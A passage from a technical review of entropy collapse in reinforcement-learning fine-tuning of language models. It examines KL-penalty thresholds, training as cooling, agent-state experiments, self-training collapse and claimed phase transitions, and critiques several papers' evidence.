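If p₀ is one in a million, the handicap is 13.8 and β\* is about 0.072. A modest reduction in β, from about 0.086 to about 0.062, raises the probability of a rewarded response from 10% to 90%.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, checked this kind of prediction in a small simulation. One response had a reward of 0.75 and another a reward of 1.0, but the second was less likely under the reference policy, with a log-probability of −5.95 against −4.05. The optimal policy should make the second response more likely than the first once β falls below 0.25/1.90, or 0.132. In the simulation, this switch happened between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, the settings on either side of that value.

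### The limit in which the change becomes a transition

The table shows how the switch changes as the rewarded responses become rarer. The last column is the distance between the 10% and 90% points, as a share of β\*.

| p₀ | β\* | β at 10% | β at 90% | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.218 | 0.417 | 0.147 | 124% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.072 | 0.086 | 0.062 | 33% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0362 | 0.0393 | 0.0335 | 16% |
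| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.00434 | 0.00438 | 0.00430 | 1.9% |

For small p₀, the relative width is about 4.4 divided by the handicap, so it approaches zero only as p₀ does. Any actual model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum response length, so Z is a finite sum of exponentials. Z is therefore smooth at every β above zero, which makes the change, strictly speaking, a crossover.

Longer responses bring the system closer to the limit. Suppose a solution needs n correct choices and the reference policy gets each one right half the time. Then p₀ is 2⁻ⁿ, and the handicap is about 0.693n. At β\*, a small fractional change in β shifts p by about a quarter of the handicap times that change, so the shift grows in proportion to n. This is the finite-size rule for a discontinuous transition, with n in place of volume.

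But β\* also shrinks towards zero, because the handicap grows with n while the reward stays at 1. In physics, energy grows with the size of the system. Boiling twice as much water takes twice as much energy, which is why the boiling point stays at 100 °C however much water there is. To keep β\* fixed, the reward would have to grow in proportion to n. With a reward of 0.1 per correct choice, β\* would settle at about 0.144, and p would jump from 0 to 1 there as n went to infinity. If the checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer of any length, the jump appears only when p is plotted against β/β\*, and the β at which it happens approaches zero.

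Averaging over prompts makes the change with β look more gradual, as it does for the change over time, because the threshold β\* differs between prompts. A prompt with p₀ of 0.1 has a β\* of 0.46, more than six times the value for a prompt with p₀ of one in a million. A prompt on which the model already succeeds more than half the time has no threshold.

The threshold also depends on the form of the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may in practice penalize KL(π₀ ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π₀). The optimal policy is then β · π₀(y) / (Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a very rare rewarded response, this gives p ≈ 1 − β whenever β is below 1. The probability reaches 10% at a β of 0.9 and 90% only at 0.1, whether p₀ is one in a million or one in a trillion. As p₀ approaches zero, the curve develops a kink at β = 1, which resembles a continuous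 transition, instead of the jump seen with KL(π ‖ π₀).

### Sudden changes of behaviour as a change of temperature

Li and Liu use the threshold to explain why fine-tuning can produce what they call "seemingly sudden" changes of behaviour. A rare behaviour overtakes a common one when its reward advantage, divided by β, exceeds its log-probability deficit under the reference policy. A small change in either the reward gap or β can therefore change which behaviour is more likely. A benchmark score may then jump, even though the base model could already produce the behaviour that is now favoured.

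They call this capability elicitation, as opposed to capability creation, in which training makes a behaviour reachable for the first time. One way to tell them apart is to sample the base model many more times. If a behaviour has a probability of one in a million, about 693,000 samples give an even chance of seeing it. The formula can't make a behaviour possible if the reference policy gives it zero probability, because zero times exp(R/β) is still zero. Li and Liu also treat some behaviours with nonzero probability as practically out of reach, such as solutions that depend on a long series of unlikely intermediate steps. Finding these may require search or rewards for partial progress.

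Li and Liu don't claim that every jump in performance is a phase transition, and they don't assume that training reaches equilibrium. Their account explains why two runs with slightly different settings could end far apart, but it doesn't explain a sudden change within one run. In an ordinary run, β and the reward rule stay fixed, so neither can cross a threshold. A sudden change within a run requires something that acts like a falling temperature.

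#### Training time as cooling

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers a candidate. Liu considers a policy that chooses among strategies shared by many prompts and trains by natural policy gradient, the method that changes each logit without multiplying by the token's probability. If strategy j starts with probability w₀(j) and solves a fraction f(j) of the prompts, then after training time t its probability is proportional to

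w₀(j) · exp(t · f(j))

This is the optimal-policy formula with t in place of 1/β. Training therefore behaves like gradual cooling, even when β is zero. In Liu's simulations, an idealized version of GRPO followed this formula very closely. Liu also uses the formula to derive Cui and colleagues' relation between accuracy and entropy, for a policy that starts with equal probabilities and whose strategies have success rates spread evenly just below the best one.

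The cooling picture predicts when a rare strategy takes over. If the strategy starts at one in a million and always succeeds where its rival always fails, its share reaches 10% at t = 11.6, 50% at 13.8 and 90% at 16.0. But this is the same growth curve as in the earlier example of a spreading approach, and the climb from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 units of time however rare the strategy was at first. The temperature view and the smooth view can therefore predict the same training curve.

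Replacing the reference policy cools a run further. If each stage reaches its optimum and then becomes the reference for the next, the exponents add up, so m stages at the same β are equivalent to one stage at β/m. DeepSeek's regular updates of the reference would have this effect. *GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same addition of exponents to supervised fine-tuning, which often comes before reinforcement learning and trains the model to imitate worked solutions. Standard supervised fine-tuning aims to put all the probability on the demonstrated token, which corresponds to a temperature of zero. *GIFT* instead uses a target at a finite temperature, which keeps some probability on other tokens. With the same reinforcement learning afterwards, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 59.6% on six benchmarks when fine-tuned this way, compared with 55.1% after standard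 fine-tuning.

### Song and Zhu's experiment with agent states

The sum Z runs over every possible text, so nobody can compute it for a real model. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, avoided this problem by applying the formula to agent states, the stages a model passes through during a task. There were only a few states, so they could count how often the model moved from each state to every other.

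They built two tasks. In the first, the model chose the next safety test for an office assistant from a set of eight and could not repeat the current test. In the second, it chose the next step in checking a heat-conduction problem. There were 12 steps arranged in a ring, and the model had four choices at each one. The reward depended only on which test or step the model chose, and the prompt did not show the reward.

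Song and Zhu trained Qwen3.5-9B for eight rounds of four updates each. They set β to 0.375 and reset the reference policy at the start of every round. If each round had reached its optimum, the equivalent β would have fallen from 0.375 after the first round to 0.047 after the eighth. After every round, they drew 4,096 samples from each state.

The model's choices shifted less than the theory allows. Song and Zhu compared the size of the shift with the reward gained and estimated that the effective β was 3.04 times the ideal value in the first task and 3.45 times in the second, or about 0.14 and 0.16 after the last round. With this one correction per task, the formula predicted the change in each transition probability from the initial model's behaviour. Predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.76 in the first task and 0.89 in the second.

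#### The order parameter

Song and Zhu then examined whether the model's moves resembled motion downhill on a single landscape. They gave each state a height, called its potential, which they estimated from the transition counts without using the rewards. If T(i→j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j, a perfect landscape would give

ln(T(i→j) / T(j→i)) = height of i − height of j

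Their order parameter r is the correlation between the two sides of this equation across pairs of states. It equals 1 if one landscape accounts for all the differences between forward and backward moves, and it is lower if the model tends to circulate around loops. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, had proved that the optimal policy satisfies the equation exactly under two conditions: the reward for a move is the difference between the scores of two states, and the reference policy has no circulation of its own. Song and Zhu extended the theory to rewards that depend on the destination. For small β they predicted

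r ≈ 1 / √(1 + θβ²)

where θ reflects the circulation in the reference policy.

The order parameter rose during training in both tasks, reaching 0.78 in the first. The estimated heights also correlated with the heights that the theory derives from the rewards, at 0.86 and 0.61. The weaker correlation means that the theory accounts for only about 37% of the variation among 12 states.

A separate experiment supports the interpretation of r. Song and Zhu added a reward for moving around the states in one direction, which no landscape can represent. Mean reward still increased with training, but the final value of r fell from 0.78 to 0.46 as they strengthened this extra reward. A rise in r therefore depends on the structure of the reward, not only on whether training succeeds. Lowering the sampling temperature concentrated the choices without raising r, so r does not simply measure how concentrated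 they are.

#### Reward and entropy moving together

The theory also links average reward, R, to state entropy, H, the entropy of the model's choice of next state. When β is small compared with the gap Δ between the best and second-best rewards,

R ≈ R_max − A · exp(−Δ/β)

H ≈ H_min + (A/β) · exp(−Δ/β)

R_max is the highest available reward, H_min is the entropy that remains when β reaches zero, and A is the same constant in both equations. The equations predict that the entropy still to lose, divided by the reward still to gain, equals 1/β.

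For one representative state in the first task, Song and Zhu fixed every quantity except A in advance. The measurements matched both curves in the later rounds but not in the earlier ones, when β was too large for the approximation. The agreement for whole tasks is weaker evidence, because there they fitted four constants to two smooth curves. Even in the later rounds, the effective β was somewhat large for the approximation, since it never fell below about 0.14 and Δ is 0.25 in the first task.

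This is good evidence that a trained model chooses among a few options according to something close to a Boltzmann distribution, but it is not evidence of a phase transition. The predicted curve for r has no threshold. Song and Zhu repeated the first task with KL coefficients from 0.2 to 5, and once they had estimated an effective β for each run, the values of r lay close to one smooth curve. Their order parameter did not separate two phases either. In another model, Gemma-4-E4B, it rose from 0.10 before training to 0.51 afterwards. The experiment also stopped well short of collapse. One trained version of Qwen3.5-9B had a state entropy of 0.976 nats, equivalent to an even choice among 2.7 of the seven available tests.

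### Runs with no penalty and runs that stop early

Many runs that show entropy collapse have no KL penalty, including those of the DAPO team, Cui and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues. Setting β to zero has a different effect from making it very small. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to correct responses, and so keeps their relative probabilities. At exactly zero, every policy that always answers correctly earns the same reward, whether it produces a thousand different solutions or repeats one, so the details of training determine which of these policies results.

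In Jin and colleagues' runs, those details were the number of updates per batch and the clipping limits. More updates could count as more cooling, but a temperature alone doesn't explain why a higher upper clipping limit increases entropy. Song and Zhu acknowledge this problem when they describe training as often out of equilibrium, and they cite Park and colleagues' clipping results as an example.

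When there is a KL penalty, it is often too weak for the threshold to matter. At DeepSeek's β of 0.001, the reward adds 1,000 to the log-odds, enough to overcome a starting probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁴. Nearly every solvable prompt is therefore far past its threshold, and the model would solve all of these prompts in equilibrium. Real training can't reach that equilibrium because it samples too few correct answers to learn from. If the success rate is one in a million, only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 responses contains a correct answer.

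Training can stop before the policy reaches equilibrium, even when the choices are easy to sample. In Song and Zhu's sweep, the effective β was close to its ideal value only when the KL coefficient was at least 1.5. At 0.375, they needed eight times as much training per round to reach it. The policy has to move further when β is smaller, so the equilibrium formula is least reliable at the small values that reasoning runs use.

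The size of the entropy loss is another difficulty. A policy's total entropy per response is the average of −ln π₀(y) over its own responses, minus KL(π ‖ π₀). Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time. Restricting it to correct responses gives a divergence of ln 5, or 1.61 nats. If correct responses are about as probable under the reference as wrong ones, total entropy falls by the same 1.61 nats, which is only 0.0016 nats per token in a 1,000-token response. Jin and colleagues' runs lost at least 0.25 nats per token. Correct responses may be more predictable than wrong ones, but they would have to be far more so to account for the difference.

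Dymetman suggests that the rest comes from what a model can easily represent. Repeating one correct answer is easy for a network, while reproducing the reference model's exact mixture of correct answers requires coordination across every token. A toy example shows the effect. The policy wrote sequences of three symbols, drawn from an alphabet of three, and a sequence was correct if its first and last symbols matched. When choosing the last symbol, however, the policy could see only the middle one. Dymetman optimized it at a series of fixed values of β:

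| β | Entropy (nats) | Most likely sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 99.6% |

The ideal policy for small β would have kept about 2.0 nats of entropy. This is a small version of the experiment needed to support a claim of phase transition. Entropy collapses, but the fall is spread over a wide range of β. A policy that could see both earlier symbols, and so could represent the ideal mixture, also collapsed at small β, apparently because early training pushed it so strongly towards correct answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to maximizing average reward itself, which a KL penalty counteracts only if its strength is carefully tuned.

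If the temperature view is right, raising β again should eventually restore the lost entropy. Each β above zero has a single optimal policy, so the policy a run settles on should not depend on the run's history. If entropy stays low, the policy must have become stuck somewhere other than the optimum.

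## The view that collapse is a sudden and irreversible transition

Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, argue that a collapsed system stays collapsed. In their account, entropy drops suddenly to a low value, without warning, once feedback passes a threshold. They present this as a universal failure of "intelligent systems", including machine-learning models, economies and evolving populations. The first version, from December 2025, stated the theory in general terms. A March 2026 revision added an explicit update rule, which makes it possible to check the claims.

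### Amplification against novelty

The model has N options. At each step, the rule raises every probability to a power α, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and mixes in a small share ε of the uniform distribution:

new p(i) = (1 − ε) · p(i)^α / Σ p(j)^α + ε/N

The control parameter is α, the power to which each option's probability is raised. When α is above 1, this favours options that are already likely. For example, squaring 0.6 and 0.4 and rescaling gives 0.69 and 0.31. The novelty term counteracts this by giving every option the same small share.

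The uniform distribution stays the same under this rule, because every option gets identical treatment. Whether it is stable depends on what happens to small departures from it. Let option i have probability 1/N + d(i), where the departures d(i) are small and add up to zero. Then

(1/N + d(i))^α ≈ (1/N)^α · (1 + α · N · d(i))

The departures cancel in the sum over all options, so rescaling gives 1/N + α · d(i). Mixing in novelty then shrinks the departure by a factor of 1 − ε:

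new d(i) ≈ (1 − ε) · α · d(i)

The multiplier (1 − ε)α is called an eigenvalue. If it is below 1, departures die away, and if it is above 1, they grow. The uniform state therefore loses stability at

α = 1/(1 − ε)

With ε at 0.003, the threshold is 1.0030, so amplification needs to be only slightly stronger than none at all.

This formula doesn't match the simulations in the first version of the paper, where the threshold was near 1.2 for the same ε. That version also claimed that the ratio of α to ε determines the outcome. If so, doubling ε would double the threshold, but under the formula it only raises the threshold from 1.0030 to 1.0060.

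### The size of the jump and the width of the hysteresis

Truong and Truong's order parameter is 1 − H/H_max, where H_max is ln N, the entropy of the uniform distribution over N options. It is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability.

The size of the jump follows from the update rule. Suppose one option has probability p and the others share the rest equally. With 50 options, an ε of 0.003 and α at its threshold, the rule leaves this distribution unchanged when p is about 0.82. The entropy there is 1.18 nats, compared with a maximum of 3.91, so the order parameter jumps from 0 to 0.698.

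Truong and Truong also report a hysteresis gap of 2.73 nats, but this is the same result in other units, since 0.698 × 3.91 is 2.73. The gap measures how far entropy falls, not how far an experimenter would have to lower α to undo the fall.

The figure of 0.698 also applies only to 50 options. Solving the same equation for 150,000 options, a realistic vocabulary size, gives a jump of about 0.91. With two options there is no jump, and entropy falls continuously as α passes the threshold.

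The collapsed state also exists below the threshold, for any α above about 1.0013, so between 1.0013 and 1.0030 the system can rest in either state. The table shows the possible resting states for 50 options and the time a small departure from uniformity takes to shrink to 37% of its initial size.

| α | Recovery time (steps) | Resting entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 | 333 | 3.91 |
| 1.0020 | 990 | 3.91 or 1.84 |
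| 1.0029 | 9,200 | 3.91 or 1.23 |
| 1.0040 | no recovery | 0.88 |

This is a discontinuous transition with hysteresis, which neither of the previous two views provides. The jump is sharp even though the system is finite, because the rule contains no random fluctuations to smooth it out.

But the collapse can be reversed. Lowering α by about 0.2%, from the threshold to just below 1.0013, removes the collapsed state, and entropy returns to its maximum. The collapse can also be slow. At an α of 1.004, a small departure takes about 2,300 steps to grow tenfold. Although the change is abrupt in α, a graph of a single run could show a long, gentle decline.

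Truong and Truong also say that the uniform state is globally stable below the threshold, meaning that the system returns to it from any starting point. This can't be true if there is hysteresis. The uniform state is only locally stable at an α of 1.002, where a leading option that starts with 4% of the probability loses its lead, but one that starts with 6% grows to 69%.

### Simulations and a small transformer

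The first version of the paper tested irreversibility by letting a simulated system collapse and then multiplying ε by 15 for 50 steps. Entropy rose, then fell again once ε returned to its old value. Truong and Truong took this as confirmation that the collapse was irreversible, but α was above the threshold throughout. The uniform state is unstable above the threshold, so entropy would fall again whether or not the collapse was reversible. A proper test would lower α and hold it at the new value.

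The case for universality is also weak. The revision divides feedback rules into two classes, and three rules in the first class behave alike. But these are the same rule with the exponent rescaled, so they are guaranteed to agree. For example, multiplying each probability by p^(α − 1) gives the same result as applying a softmax, the usual conversion from logits to probabilities, to α · ln p. For the second class, the revision reports a critical exponent, which describes how a quantity changes near a threshold, of 0.50 in a table and 0.12 in a figure. These two values describe quite different behaviour.

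The test closest to a language model used a two-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 50 tokens. Its threshold differed from the predicted one by about 15%, and Truong and Truong absorbed the difference into a fitted constant. The small vocabulary can't explain a difference this large, because simulating the rule directly with 50 options gives a threshold of 1.005, within 0.2% of the formula's prediction.

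At an ε of 0.003, the formula predicts a threshold 0.3% above 1. A shift of 15% is 50 times larger. A constant fitted to one network can make the formula match that network, but the match would count as evidence only if the same constant also predicted the threshold of a second network. The transformer may well have a threshold, but the experiment gives little support for this formula.

### Whether there is a warning

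Truong and Truong claim that autocorrelation, the similarity between a system's present state and its recent past, stays finite as α approaches the threshold. If so, disturbances would not last longer and longer, and anyone monitoring the system would get no warning.

Its proponents' own eigenvalue contradicts this view. Each step multiplies a departure from the fixed point by the eigenvalue, (1 − ε)α, which reaches 1 at the threshold. Recovery takes about 20 steps when the eigenvalue is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99, and the time grows without limit as the eigenvalue approaches 1. With small random disturbances at every step, the correlation between successive departures equals the eigenvalue, and their variance is about 10 times that of a single disturbance at 0.95 and 50 times at 0.99. Near its maximum, entropy depends on the square of the departure, so it recovers in half the time, but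 that time also diverges. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the equivalent formulas for ecosystems, in which autocorrelation tends to 1 and variance diverges as stability disappears.

A sudden jump can still be preceded by a warning. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) explain in *Early warning signals*, a review of the ecological literature, that the standard signals come from the theory of fold bifurcations, where a resting state vanishes and the system jumps to another. Experiments with yeast and cyanobacteria found slower recovery from disturbances near such points. The same slowing precedes some smooth transitions and can occur without any transition, so it is a poor way to tell one kind of change from another.

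The warning may still be hard to use. In *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011), autocorrelation averaged over 10,000 simulated runs rose before each of three kinds of transition. But in two individual runs approaching the same kind of transition, it rose in one and fell in the other. An engineer usually has only one training run to watch. In the 50-option model, recovery already takes 333 steps without amplification, so measuring a further slowdown would take thousands of steps.

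Random noise can also cause a collapse before the threshold. At an α of 1.002, a disturbance that lifts one option to 6% is enough. Boettiger and colleagues list noise-driven shifts among those that critical slowing down doesn't precede. Noise could therefore make some collapses in the model come without warning, which is a different reason from the one Truong and Truong give.

### Evidence from models trained on their own text

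The rule plausibly describes self-training, in which a model learns from text it wrote. Text that the model is likely to write appears more often in the training data, which makes the model even more likely to write it. The novelty comes from real text from outside the model.

Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, trained a small language model on children's stories for several generations, each learning partly from the previous generation's output. The share of synthetic text rose to 100% by generation 4. In the median of five runs, entropy had roughly halved by generation 4, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose out of control at generation 6. The fall in entropy therefore came two generations before the damage to the model's predictions, so it could warn of that damage, but not of the fall in entropy itself. In the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, entropy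 declined each time, from 3.48 to 0.78 over ten generations.

The damage became harder to reverse over time but remained reversible. After a weak dose of real text, a model from generation 8 had about twice the perplexity of one from generation 2, but after a strong dose their perplexities were about equal.

Zhang's settings also allow a rough check of the threshold. The story models wrote their synthetic text at a sampling temperature of 0.7, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.7, or 1.43. If real text acted as uniform novelty, the formula would require at least 30% of it. Collapse occurred in every run trained only on synthetic text and in none with a constant 50% or 73% share of real text. The threshold could therefore be 30%, or almost anywhere between zero and 50%, and these results don't show whether it is sharp. For GPT-2, 10% real text was enough to stop the decline,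 possibly because real text is far from uniform.

### Rewarding what is right and amplifying what is likely

The theory fits reinforcement learning less well, starting with its order parameter. The model in Jin and colleagues' experiments started with an entropy of 0.37 nats out of a possible 11.9, so its order parameter was 0.97 before reinforcement learning. It was at most 0.998 afterwards. On this scale, a pretrained model has already collapsed. The jump in the theory starts from a uniform distribution, and pretrained models are far from uniform.

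It is also unclear whether the options should be tokens or whole responses. The transformer test used tokens, but a checker rewards whole responses, and amplifying the two can give different results. Suppose a response begins with token a or token b, each with probability 0.5. Token a has one possible continuation, and token b has ten equally likely ones. Squaring the token probabilities and rescaling leaves the split at 50 to 50. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole responses raises token a to 91%, because token b's probability is spread over ten responses. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) proves the general result that the gap between the two methods depends on how varied the continuations are.

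The main difference is that Truong and Truong's rule amplifies a response for being likely, whereas RLVR amplifies it for earning a reward. If a model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time, squaring and renormalizing the probabilities cuts the right answer to 1.2%. RLVR instead makes the right answer more likely, because the checker rewards it.

The two also treat equally good answers differently. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) consider an update that maximizes advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. It multiplies each probability by exp(ηA), where η is the step size and A the advantage. Two correct answers have the same advantage, so if one is three times as likely as the other, it remains so, whereas squaring would make it nine times as likely. The optimal policy under a KL penalty also preserves these ratios,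 yet trained models still lose diversity, as *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) points out.

#### Self-amplification inside GRPO

Part of the explanation is that the basic policy gradient, which GRPO uses, does contain a form of self-amplification. It can learn only from responses that it samples, so a common correct answer receives more updates than a rare one. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show that, on average, the log-ratio of two correct answers changes at a rate proportional to

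A · (π(1) − π(2))

where A is the advantage they share, and π(1) and π(2) are their probabilities. The more likely answer pulls further ahead at every step. Under Truong and Truong's power, before novelty is mixed in, the change in the log-ratio is

(α − 1) · ln(p(1)/p(2))

Both expressions favour the more probable answer, but they behave differently when answers are rare. Answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 have a ratio of 2, as do answers with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, so raising the probabilities to a power widens both ratios equally. For the same advantage, the policy gradient separates the first pair 30 times as fast as the second.

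Rad and colleagues derive that an approach's share of the correct responses, y(i), grows when it is greater than Σ y(j)², the sum of the squared shares. For three approaches with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 0.38, so only the first grows. Eventually the approach with the largest initial share accounts for all correct responses. The sign reverses for wrong responses, and their shares even out as their total shrinks. GRPO therefore concentrates correct responses and spreads out wrong ones, whereas the power rule would concentrate both.

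This process also has no threshold. Plain GRPO has no novelty term to oppose the amplification (ε = 0), so any lead grows. Lochab and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with three correct answers and β = 0. Even when the policy started uniform, random differences in sampling gave one answer a lead, and GRPO then concentrated the policy on it.

They call the loss irreversible once an answer's probability falls far below 1/K, where K is the number of responses in a group. With 16 responses per group, an answer with probability 0.001 appears in only 1.6% of groups. It still receives a positive update each time it appears, so recovery is slow and unlikely but possible. The cause is a shortage of samples, whereas in Truong and Truong's model it is a second stable state.

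Lochab and colleagues also penalized unequal shares among correct answers. The penalty raised coverage on AIME 2024 by up to 10 percentage points at 64 attempts, with competitive single-attempt accuracy. This gain supports their account of the cause, because the penalty acts directly on the differences that GRPO amplifies.

#### When the two coincide

Reinforcement learning and self-amplification become identical if the reward is the reference model's own log-probability. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, studied this reward as a way for a model to improve without outside feedback. Substituting ln π₀(y) for R(y) in the formula for the optimal policy gives

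π₀(y) · exp(ln π₀(y) / β) = π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β)

before rescaling. Tomihari and Sato point out that this is exactly the reference distribution raised to a power, with α = 1 + 1/β. A β of 1 squares the probabilities, and a β of 0.1 raises them to the eleventh power. To match Truong and Truong's model in full, training would also have to make each new policy the next reference and mix in uniform novelty at every round. With an ε of 0.003, the uniform state would then be unstable at any β below about 332.

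More generally, the match requires the reward to increase linearly with log-probability. A checker that gives every correct answer the same reward can't meet this condition when some correct answers are more likely than others. Rewards based on a model's own confidence or on a majority vote come closer to meeting it.

Tomihari and Sato show that the covariance between correctness and log-probability determines the gain in accuracy, so the effect depends on whether likely answers tend to be right. If a model gives one answer a probability of 90% and another 10%, squaring and renormalizing the probabilities raises accuracy to 98.8% when the first answer is correct, but lowers it to 1.2% when the second is correct. Entropy falls by the same amount in both cases.

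## The view that reasoning is learned at a continuous critical point and then freezes

The formulas for single updates leave out interactions between problems. A group of physicists has proposed a model that includes these interactions by representing reasoning as a walk on a graph, where different problems can share part of a route. In their account, a language model learns each new skill at a continuous phase transition. The shared routes then become hard to change, so entropy falls and the language model rarely finds new solutions.

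### Reasoning as a walk on a graph

At most steps, a language model gives nearly all the probability to one token, but at a few steps it splits the probability among several. In one response, for example, it gave "Since" 68% and "The" 17%. In *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2025) call each run of nearly certain tokens a concept and treat each uncertain point as a choice of the next concept. A response is then a path through a network of concepts, from the question to the answer.

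Their concept-network model, or CoNet, replaces the language model with a random graph of 8,000 nodes, each with five neighbours. One node is the question and another is the answer. A walker starts at the question and moves to a neighbouring node at each step. Its probability of moving from node i to node j is

π(j | i) = θ(i, j) / Σ θ(i, k)

where the sum runs over the neighbours k of node i, and θ measures the strength of each connection. A walk succeeds if it reaches the answer within 200 steps. In each round of training, the walker makes 10,000 attempts. A rule similar to GRPO then strengthens the connections used in walks that did better than average and weakens those used in the others.

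An untrained walker wanders, and if it chose among the five neighbours with equal probability, it would find the answer in about 2% of attempts. Around training step 30, the success rate rises steeply along an S-shaped curve, and the average path gets much shorter. By step 34, most walks follow a single seven-step route.

Cai and colleagues treat the success rate as the order parameter and call the change a continuous phase transition for two reasons. First, the variance of the path length peaks sharply as the success rate climbs, which they compare to the peak in the specific heat of liquid helium as it becomes a superfluid. Second, the lengths of long walks follow a power law at that point, with the probability of a path of length L proportional to L^(−0.16). Power laws are typical of critical points, where fluctuations have no characteristic size. After the climb, long detours become exponentially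 rare.

### One addition problem and a set of physics calculations

Cai and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a single problem, adding two seven-digit numbers in base 7, and its success rate followed an S-shaped curve. Accuracy on 128 other additions of the same kind peaked at about 7% while the training curve was climbing, then declined, although the model still solved the training problem every time. They concluded that a model generalizes best at the critical point and named the approach "learning at criticality".

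They then applied it to Matsubara sums, a kind of symbolic calculation in the quantum theory of many particles. Each sum corresponds to a diagram, and the sums get harder as the diagram gains loops. Training took place in three stages, each of which they aimed to end at its transition:

1. Qwen3-8B trained on diagrams with at most one loop. Afterwards it could solve a difficult two-loop sum, the "sunrise" diagram, in about 0.01% of attempts.
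2. It trained on the sunrise diagram alone and reached about 50%. Its success on other kinds of two-loop diagram, which it had not trained on, rose from almost nothing to about 5%.
3. It trained on all diagrams with up to two loops.

The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 12.5 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
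| Qwen3-32B | 47.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained on the task | 45.0 | 18.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after one-loop training | 90.2 | 25.5 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B after two-loop training | 97.5 | 56.9 | 9.5 | 1.7 |

The gain on three-loop sums is substantial, since the training included no such sums. But the table has no model trained far past its transition, so it doesn't show that stopping at the transition caused the gain. The two larger models had no training on the task.

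The peak in generalization is better evidence that the timing matters, but it doesn't require a critical point. Models often do best on new problems if training stops early, before they fit the details of their training examples, and overfitting is an obvious risk with a single example. The smooth two-answer equation also predicts the steep climb when success is rare at first. With η = 0.1, it predicts that the probability of success takes 973 steps to rise from 0.01% to 10%, and then only 53 more to reach 90%.

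### Evidence for a critical point

The variance peak has a simple explanation. Successful walks are short, while failed ones continue to the 200-step limit. Suppose that every successful walk takes seven steps and that a fraction p of walks succeed. The variance of the path length is then

p(1 − p) × (200 − 7)²

This is zero when every walk fails or every walk succeeds, and it peaks at about 9,300 when half of them succeed. Any yes-or-no outcome, such as a coin toss, has its greatest variance when both results are equally likely. *How LLMs Learn to Reason* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, explains the peak in much the same way. Almost all walks fail before the climb, one route dominates after it, and the two kinds of walk coexist during it. The paper nevertheless describes the peak as a hallmark of a continuous phase transition.

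In this calculation, the height of the peak depends on the 200-step limit, not on the number of nodes. In finite-size scaling, a peak that stays the same as the system grows indicates a crossover. Doubling the step limit would make the peak about four times as high, but only because failed walks would last longer.

The power law is no more convincing. With an exponent below 1, the probabilities of all possible lengths would add up to infinity without a cutoff, which here is the 200-step limit. The limit also determines the average length, which for an exponent of 0.16 is about 46% of whatever maximum the experimenter chooses. Between 10 and 200 steps, the probability falls by only 38%, as it would for an exponential with a decay length of 400 steps.

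An untrained walker would also produce a nearly flat distribution. After about 20 steps on a graph of 8,000 nodes, it has roughly the same chance of reaching the answer at every later step, about 1 in 10,700. Cai and colleagues find the same power law early in training, among walks with an odd number of steps. Since the power law is already present before the transition, it is weak evidence of criticality.

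Results for several graph sizes could settle the matter, but Cai and colleagues report only one. Hu and colleagues used a graph of 800 nodes, but they also changed the number of neighbours, the step limit and the number of questions, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of size. They attribute the smoother learning curves of real language models to finite size, but don't measure how the curves change with size. They also leave open the effect of the limit on response length.

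The claim also lacks a proper control parameter, since Cai and colleagues use the training step as one. By contrast, in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) locate a critical point in the variances of a deep network's initial weights and biases, which an experimenter sets. At that point, a power law replaces exponential decay, and they calculate the corrections for networks of finite size.

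### How shared routes merge and freeze

Hu and colleagues extended CoNet from one question to 128. All the questions use the same graph and transition probabilities, so their routes often meet. If two questions need the same exit from a shared node, success on one makes success on the other more likely, and the routes merge. If they need different exits, they compete, because the probabilities of the exits must add to 1. Hu and colleagues call this competition "frustration", a term from the physics of magnetic materials in which no arrangement satisfies all the interactions between atoms at once.

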